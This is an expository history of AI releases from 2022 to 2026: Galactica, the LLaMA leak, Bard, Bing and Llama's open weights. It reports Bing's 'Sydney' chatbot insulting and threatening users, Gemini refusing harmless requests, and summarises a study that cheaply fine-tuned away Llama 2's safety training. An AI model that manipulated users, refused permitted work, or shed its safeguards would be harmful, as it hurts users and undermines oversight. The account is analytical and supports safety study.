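Meta, the owner of Facebook, was more willing than Google to let the public try its chatbots. It put two experimental language models online in 2022, both before ChatGPT, and got a hostile reception each time. It limited its next model, LLaMA, to approved researchers, but the model leaked within about a week.

### Two public demos

The first was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Fortune (2023) described "a barrage of bad press" over replies that were sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiracy-minded. Meta defended both demos by saying they produced feedback that would improve later models. OpenAI gave much the same reason for releasing early.

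Galactica followed on 15 November. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for scientific work, built in five sizes from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The team trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most developers used far more text, much of it scraped from the web, and the team wanted to show that a smaller, carefully chosen collection could do better. They hoped scientists would eventually put questions to such a model instead of using a search engine. They also kept the largest version small enough to run on a single server so other researchers could use it.

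The team asked Galactica to write out 434 well-known equations from their names. It got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for a recent version of GPT-3. It did worse on chemical reactions (43.1%) and on assigning minerals to their groups (29.4%). On TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of whether a model answers truthfully, it scored 26%. These results were mostly better than those of other models, but Galactica was still a poor reference work because it got about a third of the equations wrong.

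Users noticed at once. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and found the answers wrong or biased every time, though they "sounded right and authoritative". AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reported that the model attributed one nonexistent paper to a real researcher at Meta and another to a real researcher at Google. Black feared that other scientists would cite such papers. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* reported that Galactica also described land squids and gave 29 as the highest prime number.

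The demo invented citations partly because of its "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had turned it up. This made the prose better and the citations less accurate.

Accounts differ on how offensive the demo was. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* said Galactica had avoided the racism of earlier chatbots. But AI Weirdness, a blog about machine learning failures, mentioned "profoundly racist content", and The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* also cited reports of hate speech. Taylor and colleagues had found Galactica less toxic than comparable models, but their test scored continuations only 20 tokens long. Demo users could request a whole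 article on any subject, and Taylor recalled that many did so maliciously.

On 17 November the team announced that it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models remained available to researchers. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, raised the question of what it meant to pause a demo while the models stayed available. In practice, only technically skilled users kept access. Hugging Face's log (2022) shows that staff switched off the box for trying the largest version on 18 November, but the model's page stayed up. That page, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, still offered the model in 2026 under a licence that forbids commercial use.

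AI Weirdness tested a copy of Galactica on Hugging Face after Meta's demo had closed. The copy was the "base" version, with 1.3 billion parameters, which got only 20.5% of the equations right in Meta's own test. Its worst answers are therefore weak evidence about the largest version, although Black and others had found similar faults in the original demo.

Meta had withdrawn only the demo, the easiest part of the release to withdraw. Anyone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk could still download the weights and do so without Meta seeing. Closing the demo did protect people who might have trusted its answers, the reason Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, gave VentureBeat (2023) a year later. Taylor hinted to Lambert that there were other reasons, which would surprise people, but said he wasn't sure he could discuss them.

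### Why ChatGPT fared better

ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks after Galactica's demo closed. It became hugely popular even though it also made things up, as *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* noted at the time. The two products differed in several documented ways.

| | Galactica demo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow requests | Sample tasks mixed into the general training text | Sample conversations written by people, then training on people's rankings of replies |
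| Refusals | A filter on the demo | Training to decline harmful requests, plus a separate filter |
| Warning to users | Outputs "may be unreliable" | May "occasionally" be incorrect or misleading |
| Advertised use | Summarising research, solving maths problems, writing scientific articles and code | Conversation, including follow-up questions |

The difference in training matters when a user types something false. A model trained mainly to continue text will often continue a false statement as if it were true. AI Weirdness gave Galactica the start of a sentence about the number of giraffes that had flown on a lunar mission, and Galactica filled in 28. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT with a similar false premise, asking it to describe Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, while InstructGPT, a closely related model, wrote that he was very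 excited to be there. OpenAI chose this example to make ChatGPT look good, but it does show that training a model to follow instructions isn't enough to make it correct false premises.

Taylor and colleagues had included sample tasks in Galactica's training, but these made up only about 0.3% of the text, and few were dialogues. They wrote that further training to follow instructions would probably be useful. Taylor later described the demo, in a comment quoted by Willison (2023), as "a base model without checks", released by an overstretched team of eight. The team released it partly to find out what scientists would ask, so that it could use their questions in later training. Like OpenAI, the team wanted to learn from real use, but it had skipped preparation that might have kept the demo online long enough to learn much.

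Galactica's filter was also crude. It blocked text about naked mole rats but let through instructions for making a bomb from fertiliser, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT's filter would also block some harmless content and miss some harmful content. Still, a quick trial in Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* found that ChatGPT avoided the worst kinds of answer.

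Meta's warnings were, if anything, blunter than OpenAI's. Meta told users on its website, in capital letters, never to follow a language model's advice without verifying it, as The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* reported. On ChatGPT's screen, OpenAI mentioned occasional errors and said it wanted outside feedback to make its systems safer, according to The Hustle. Black thought a warning was not enough, because nobody could take back false text once it had spread (The Decoder, *Danger to science*).

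Whether any of these differences explains the two receptions is conjecture. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics, complaining when the demo closed that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". He also played down OpenAI's achievement, saying in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* that several laboratories had built similar tools. If the technology was much the same, something else must explain the different receptions, and LeCun seems to have thought it was hostility.

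This view has some support. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that distrust of Meta had probably contributed, since Stability AI had released its image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Taylor doubted that training on human feedback would have saved Galactica, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election. But LeCun's explanation leaves out the complaint by Black and others that Galactica presented false science as fact. They had tested the answers and found them wrong, and would presumably have objected to the same answers from another company.

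Pineau's explanation is more convincing. She told VentureBeat that people had expected too much of the research and treated a research project as a finished product. Meta was partly responsible, since it had advertised Galactica as a tool for scientific work, where false answers matter more than they do when someone asks a chatbot for a poem. Pineau also said that Galactica made things up less than other models did. Its TruthfulQA score gives some support for that claim when it is compared with older models, but the Galactica paper came out before ChatGPT and so has no comparison with it.

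Ng would have preferred Meta to test Galactica with a limited group before opening it to everyone. Pineau said that if she were doing it again, Meta would "just manage the release".

### Models for approved researchers

Meta had released a model this way before. In May 2022 it offered the weights of OPT-175B, a language model the same size as GPT-3, to researchers who applied, and let anyone download smaller versions. OPT-175B was not especially good, and got 8.9% right in Taylor and colleagues' equation test, far behind GPT-3.

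LLaMA was a much better model. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, it outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested and PaLM, a far larger Google model, on all but two. Researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for the weights if they accepted a non-commercial licence.

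When someone asked LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form, he answered that the last time Meta had released a language model to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". Meta had required applications for OPT-175B six months before Galactica, so the form was a return to its earlier practice. Galactica may well have made Meta more careful, though, and Pineau confirmed that Meta applied lessons from it to the next models.

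Sending weights to individually approved researchers gives a developer much less control than offering an API, because a single careless or defiant recipient can make the weights public. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Checking applicants carefully therefore does not help much once many have been approved.

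### The leak

About a week after Meta began taking applications, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a BitTorrent link to the whole LLaMA package. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Users soon uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face too. Meta filed takedown requests, which could remove copies from websites but not from people's own computers.

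The need for expensive hardware did little to limit who could run LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single A100, a data-centre chip, and that Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. People could now run at home a model that Meta had meant for research institutions, with no filter and no record of what they asked.

In one early use, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If so, this misuse did not depend on the leak, and Meta's application process had failed to prevent it.

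*Runaway LLaMA* nevertheless favoured wide access, arguing that earlier open models had done much more good than harm. This may be right, but nobody could measure the harm well, as OpenAI had found with GPT-2. LLaMA was far more capable than GPT-2, so a mistake could do more damage, and Meta could not withdraw the model as it had withdrawn the Galactica demo.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained to follow instructions. They had paid less than $500 for an OpenAI model to write 52,000 training examples, and put the cost of the training itself at less than $100. OpenAI kept its own weights private, but it sold the access that the researchers used to produce these examples. Following instructions was one of the things that had set ChatGPT apart from Galactica, and others could now add this ability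 to a small model for under $600. They could just as easily use the same method to teach a model to follow harmful instructions.

The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* described this as ironic, because conscientious researchers would respect Meta's licence while people with worse intentions used the leaked copy.

In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread widely, given how few protections were in place, and asked how the company had assessed the risks before release. In July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

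## How ChatGPT changed Google and Microsoft, December 2022 to 2024

Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, Google had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to more than 180 countries and territories. Bard at first ran on a small version of LaMDA. Microsoft moved faster, adding an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Both companies said they needed public feedback to improve their products, which was also OpenAI's first reason for releasing early.

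### The "code red"

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, according to Grant and Metz of The New York Times, who had obtained an internal memo and an audio recording. Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May 2023. Trust and Safety deals with harmful content, so the reassignment presumably moved some people from looking for problems in products to helping launch them.

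A second New York Times report, which Deccan Herald carried in January, drew on a slide presentation about Google's plans. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. For the search demonstration, it gave priority to getting facts right and keeping out misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to reduce hateful, dangerous or false output without expecting to prevent it. The presentation also described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept in a release.

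Google could protect search by holding its chatbot to a different standard, offering it separately under another name and telling people not to expect too much of it. Google's slides listed the main risks as copyright, privacy and antitrust, all areas where courts or governments could act against the company. A spokesperson said Google was testing its technology to make sure it was helpful and safe.

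Waiting had become riskier for Google since it held LaMDA back, because advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Three years later, Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI's chief executive had also declared a "code red", this time over Google's models.

### Bard, February to May 2023

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft planned to present the new Bing. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) said that trusted testers would get Bard first and the public would get it "in the coming weeks". Google chose a much smaller version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power, so more people could use it and send feedback. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people use a chatbot, though a smaller model may also make more mistakes.

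The first mistake appeared in a short animated ad from Google, in which Bard suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, according to South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such pictures, as The Conversation pointed out.

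Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. They attributed the fall to Bard's wrong answer, an event that failed to impress, and a fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, so it doesn't show how much the wrong answer alone cost Alphabet. Still, the error damaged the reputation Google had been trying to protect, and Google could have caught it by looking up the answer.

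At a Google staff meeting in early March, one employee called Bard's first demo "demoralizing" and another described the launch as "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", Fortune (2023) reported. A manager replied that Bard had not launched and that Google was only testing it. Pichai rejected the "knee-jerk" criticism, saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time.

Google opened a waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Fortune (2023) noted that the company did not say how many people it would admit. In a memo to staff that Newsio (2023) reproduced, Pichai wrote that 80,000 employees had helped to test Bard and that Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers. He warned that "things will go wrong" but called user feedback critical to improving the product and the technology behind it.

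Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called Bard "an early experiment". This time Google deliberately showed a wrong answer, in which Bard gave the wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Bard offered several drafts of each reply and a button for checking it on Google Search, and Google limited the number of exchanges in a conversation. Hsiao and Collins published no measurements of accuracy or safety, although the LaMDA paper had reported both a year earlier.

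Users soon found faults that were embarrassing mainly to Google. On the day the waiting list opened, a security researcher asked Bard about the American government's antitrust case against Google, and Bard's answer expressed hope that the court would break up the company. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, quoted a spokesperson's reply that Bard should not endorse a viewpoint on subjective topics.

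In May Google removed the waiting list and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. In *What’s ahead for Bard*, Google again said it wanted more people to try the chatbot and share feedback. It had just moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2, which it called "a far more capable large language model". Bard's testers had spent most of the previous months with the small LaMDA model, so some of what they learned about its faults would not apply to PaLM 2.

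### What employees told Bloomberg

In April 2023 Bloomberg published a much more critical account of Bard's launch, based on internal documents and on 18 current and former Google employees. Insurance Journal republished it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One employee who tested Bard before its release wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

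In March, members of Google's AI governance team submitted a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. The most serious claim in Bloomberg's report, attributed to its sources, was that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them. The evidence for the report's main claims varies a good deal in strength.

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A tester called Bard "a pathological liar" | Screenshots of an internal discussion | None reported |
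| Nearly 7,000 people viewed a plea not to launch Bard | A message in an internal group, which Bloomberg quoted | None reported |
| Google told ethics staff not to obstruct AI products | Unnamed current and former employees | Responsible AI remains a top priority |
| Leaders thought people would forgive faults in an "experiment" | Unnamed employees | None reported |
| Gennai overruled the risk evaluation | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | The decision was not hers alone |

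Gennai's reply left much of this account undisputed. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the longer list to senior leaders in product, research and business. They then approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In the statement Bloomberg printed, she did not deny that her team had advised against the launch. If her version is right, several senior people knew of the risks and went ahead, which is better evidence of a change in company policy than one manager's decision would be.

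She also defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that the usual review steps did not normally apply to demos. An anonymous Google source rejected this outright, according to Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. If Gennai was correct, calling Bard an "experiment" both warned users to expect mistakes and reduced the checks that Google made before release.

Bloomberg also reported that Google scored products in several categories before launch. In December 2022, according to the report, Gennai told colleagues that "80, 85 percent" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough to launch, where they might otherwise have aimed for 99%. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety.

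The employees who spoke to Bloomberg may not have been typical. Google had announced about 12,000 job cuts in January, and its responsible AI team had lost at least three people. Other employees thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Some believed that the public should get new technology as soon as possible so that feedback could improve it, which was similar to OpenAI's argument for learning from use.

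### Bing and "Sydney"

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. It planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks and wanted "critical feedback" to improve its models (Microsoft, 2023). Bing's users got an early version of GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI itself released the model to ChatGPT users.

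Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of the chatbot in India since late 2020, under the code name Sydney. In November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney was rude. The chatbot could therefore give hostile replies before the launch, though one complaint does not prove that the developers knew of a wider problem.

In some long conversations, Microsoft's new Bing called itself Sydney and insulted or threatened users. In the best-known case, it told a reporter that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife.

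About a week after the launch, Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that Bing could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions. Bing also tended to copy the user's tone, which resulted in what Microsoft called "a style we didn't intend". On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions a session and 50 a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 a few days later, and kept relaxing them over the following months.

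Microsoft said that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Its figures give this some support. Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge* that users had more than 45 million chats in the first month. At roughly three chats per session, that is about 15 million sessions. The limits kept that average down, but most people probably had short conversations anyway. If, for illustration, one session in 1,000 would run to 15 questions, a test of 500 ordinary sessions would more likely than not include none that long, while 15 million sessions would include about 15,000.

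However, testers don't have to imitate ordinary users. Anyone who set out to hold a long, provocative conversation could have found the fault in an afternoon, so the launch exposed a failure of testing. Microsoft did learn from the public why people would hold such conversations. Some used Bing for "social entertainment", a use the company said it had not fully envisaged, and a few talked to it for two hours. By May, Microsoft (2023) was crediting the preview with helping it offer Bing to more people.

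Google may also have benefited from Microsoft's experience with Bing. When Google opened Bard's waiting list a month later, it had already capped the length of conversations. Hsiao and Collins did not mention Bing, but Google could have learned from Microsoft's trouble without suffering the same embarrassment.

### Google's corrections after launch

Google renamed Bard to Gemini on 8 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). The app had recently become able to generate pictures, including pictures of people. Users found that it drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities and often left out white people. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

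Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for the errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google had overcorrected for known faults of earlier image generators.

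Google could have found the first problem before release by testing a few requests for historical scenes. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. He said he could not promise that Gemini would never again produce offensive or inaccurate results, but he did promise that Google would act whenever it identified a problem.

Google tested AI Overviews, which puts a written answer above the usual search results, for much longer. It had offered the feature for a year as an experiment called Search Generative Experience, according to 9to5Google (2024), before releasing it to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that Google expected AI Overviews to reach hundreds of millions of people within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year.

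Users soon shared answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that the first came from a satirical article republished by a geological software provider, and the second from a discussion forum. The system was designed to show only information that top web results supported, so it could still repeat a joke that appeared in those results.

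Google said it had tested AI Overviews with typical queries, on a share of real searches, and through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to produce bad results. But it added that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries would have missed the question. This makes AI Overviews a better example of learning from release than Bing or Gemini's pictures. Still, satire and jokes are an obvious hazard for a system that summarises the web, and Google had not dealt with them adequately after a year of use by volunteers.

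Google made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews, including limits on the use of satire and forum advice. It reported content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million unique queries that showed an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, not ordinary factual errors. Google said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the website excerpts it already showed in search, and gave no accuracy figures for either.

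### Whether Google adopted OpenAI's reasoning

Before ChatGPT appeared, Google was already collecting feedback through AI Test Kitchen, and so had accepted one of OpenAI's three reasons for early release, learning from users. It gave the same reason for releasing Bard to a much larger audience. The Bard announcements by Pichai and by Hsiao and Collins were mainly about improving a product. They did not include OpenAI's other two reasons, that society needed time to adapt and that small steps would avoid a dangerous leap.

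OpenAI's influence on the timing is much clearer. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, during a "code red" and a day before Microsoft's event. Anyone could use ChatGPT from the first day, but Google released Bard in stages, first to employees, then to trusted testers, then to people on a waiting list in two countries, and only then to most of the world. This was closer to how OpenAI released GPT-3, though limited computing power and fear for Google's reputation could explain it as well as any theory of safe release.

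Google therefore adopted OpenAI's timing but only one of its reasons, one that any company with an unfinished product could give. It learned from its releases, but mostly about particular faults. A year after the telescope error, it launched an image feature with a problem it had missed and that a few test requests would have revealed.

Google's reversal also strongly supports the objection that releases speed up competitors. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google had lowered its safety standards for some products, sped up its reviews and launched a chatbot that its own risk reviewers had reportedly judged not ready.

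## Meta's open weights from Llama 2 to Muse, July 2023 to 2026

Four and a half months after LLaMA leaked, Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. It kept publishing the weights of its best models until the spring of 2025. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. By October 2026, Meta was selling access to its strongest model while publishing the weights of an older one.

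### Llama 2 and Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The licence allowed commercial use, but any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Very few companies had that many users, and most of them competed with Meta. The licence also forbade using Llama 2's output to improve other language models.

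Meta's paper on Llama 2 described red-teaming by more than 350 people. At first, testers of the 7-billion-parameter version found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that made it break Meta's rules. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate had fallen to 0.45. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back, saying it had not had time to red-team that model sufficiently.

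Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg called the largest the first open model at the frontier. Meta kept the 700-million-user limit but began letting developers use Llama's output to train other models. It also published two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

In the cyber study, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices, tried to break into computer systems set up for the purpose. Each person first attempted a challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta found no significant improvement when people had the model. Practice from the first challenge should, if anything, have made the model look more useful than it was, which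 strengthens the result. But with 31 people in each group, Meta could easily have missed a modest effect.

In the study of chemical and biological weapons, Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no relevant training and others had a moderate amount. Meta randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a Llama 3 model with extra tools, such as search. Specialists then judged the plans. Meta again found no significant uplift, either across all the teams or when it separated the chemical from the biological scenarios. It concluded that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

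These tests were much better evidence than the red-teaming of Llama 2, because they measured what people could do with the model against what they could already do without it. But they covered only planning on paper. A model might be more useful to someone whose laboratory experiment had just failed, or to someone who worked with it for months.

### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

On the day Llama 3.1 came out, Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. His commercial argument started from Meta's experience with Apple, whose rules restrict what Meta's apps can do on iPhones. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also argued that if enough developers built on Llama, they would produce tools and cheaper ways of running it that Meta could use. Giving models away cost Meta little, because it did not make its money by selling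 access to them.

Meta had another reason to want cheap models. It mainly puts AI into its own products, as Chavez pointed out in *Sam vs. Zuck on the Geopolitics of AI*, and it did not want a model supplier to become successful enough to threaten its advertising business. OpenAI makes its money from the models themselves, so it had the opposite interest, and each chief executive recommended the policy that suited his company.

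In his safety argument, Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate harm. He thought open models would be less likely to cause accidents because many outsiders could inspect them. He expected governments and large companies, which could run the same models on far more computers, to keep malicious individuals and small groups in check. He thought secrecy was useless against hostile states because they could steal the weights, and wrote that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies".

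The argument about small groups is strongest where defenders can turn extra computing power into protection, such as by searching their own software for flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a government with a thousand times as many chips as a terrorist group still has to make and distribute a vaccine. The point about theft is also weaker than it looks, because publishing a model gives it to everybody, not just to a state that could steal it.

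Zuckerberg also proposed judging harm by first asking whether a model can help someone do more damage than they could with information quickly found through a search engine. Researchers were already arguing about a more careful version of that question.

### The argument over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They list six steps:

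1. Say what the threat is, and who would carry it out.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to establish how much risk open models added. Many warnings were based on evidence that a model could produce dangerous text, without a check of whether a web search would find the same text. Meta's two uplift studies made that comparison, and they are the best numerical support the defenders had for Llama 3.1.

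Critics reply that a developer cannot rely on safeguards that anyone can remove. In the October 2023 paper *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain the largest Llama 2 chat model until it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets. The retrained model did about as well as the original on tests of general ability. Meta's months of red-teaming therefore protected people who used Llama 2 as supplied, but offered almost no protection against anyone willing to retrain it.

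Lermen and his colleagues showed that a user can make an open model answer anything, and Meta's studies suggested that in 2024 the answers didn't help much. Both findings can be true, so the useful test is to remove a model's safeguards and then measure what it can do.

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make it at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" level of danger. It was at most slightly better at biology than open models from other developers. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing the weights.

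Comparing a new model only with the best existing open model can hide a cumulative increase in risk, however, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the last. No single release would look alarming, but after eight, an attacker would be more than twice as likely to succeed (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A developer can avoid this problem by also measuring against a fixed baseline, such as internet access without a language model, as Meta did in 2024.

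Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data so that the model never learned it. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than earlier methods. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an attacker can supply it with a search tool.

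By 2026 the argument had become fiercer and more political. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, defended open weights. He argued that a developer can cut off access only for its own customers, and that the people critics worry about were never customers. This goes too far, since OpenAI found state-backed hackers among its own users and closed their accounts. His better point is that Hugging Face hosts about two million open models, and many of the strongest come from developers beyond the US government's reach, so those models stay available even if an American company keeps its weights private.

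thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, took the opposite side under a heading which declared that open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. His argument about legislation is simple. If a law lets anyone publish any model regardless of the danger, it cannot also prevent catastrophic misuse of published models. That is sound, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model has to be before a law should stop its release. CFG's *Beyond the binary* looks for ground between them, supporting openness where someone can manage the risks and calling for more public spending on preparedness. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* adds a benefit that discussions of misuse tend to leave out: open models could give the American military more suppliers to choose from.

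### Llama 4 and the missing Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only some of these groups for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run them. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token. Meta kept the 700-million-user limit in the licence and withheld the models from individuals and companies based in the European Union, though Europeans could use other companies' products that contained them.

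Meta published less safety evidence for Llama 4 than it had for Llama 3.1. In the model card, Meta said that experts had designed tests for chemical and biological risks, but gave no results. For cyberattacks, it gave only its conclusion that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. It published no new uplift study to follow the two from 2024.

People paid more attention to LMArena, a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like chess ratings, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the time. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta had tuned that version to appeal to voters, and its answers were noticeably chatty and full of emoji. The version people could download was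 different, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules. Three weeks later, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4. Publishing only the best score from many variants exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score higher by luck. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points either way, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high.

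Some critics went further and alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark questions, as *Life After Llama* recounts. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied this and blamed uneven results on early problems in other companies' software. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different versions used for different tests. His account supports the complaint about the leaderboard but not the allegation about training data.

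Meta announced the third and largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April 2025 but never released it. The model had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta said that it was still training but already beat leading rivals on several science and mathematics tests, a claim that outsiders could not check. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. On this evidence, Meta withheld Behemoth because it was disappointing, and no report suggests that it was too dangerous to release.

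### Muse Spark

Meta rebuilt its AI work around new people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This reservation wasn't new, since he had told an interviewer in 2024 that Meta would not publish a model if doing so became irresponsible. But he was now giving safety as a reason not to release some models openly, after presenting openness as the safer course in his letter a year earlier.

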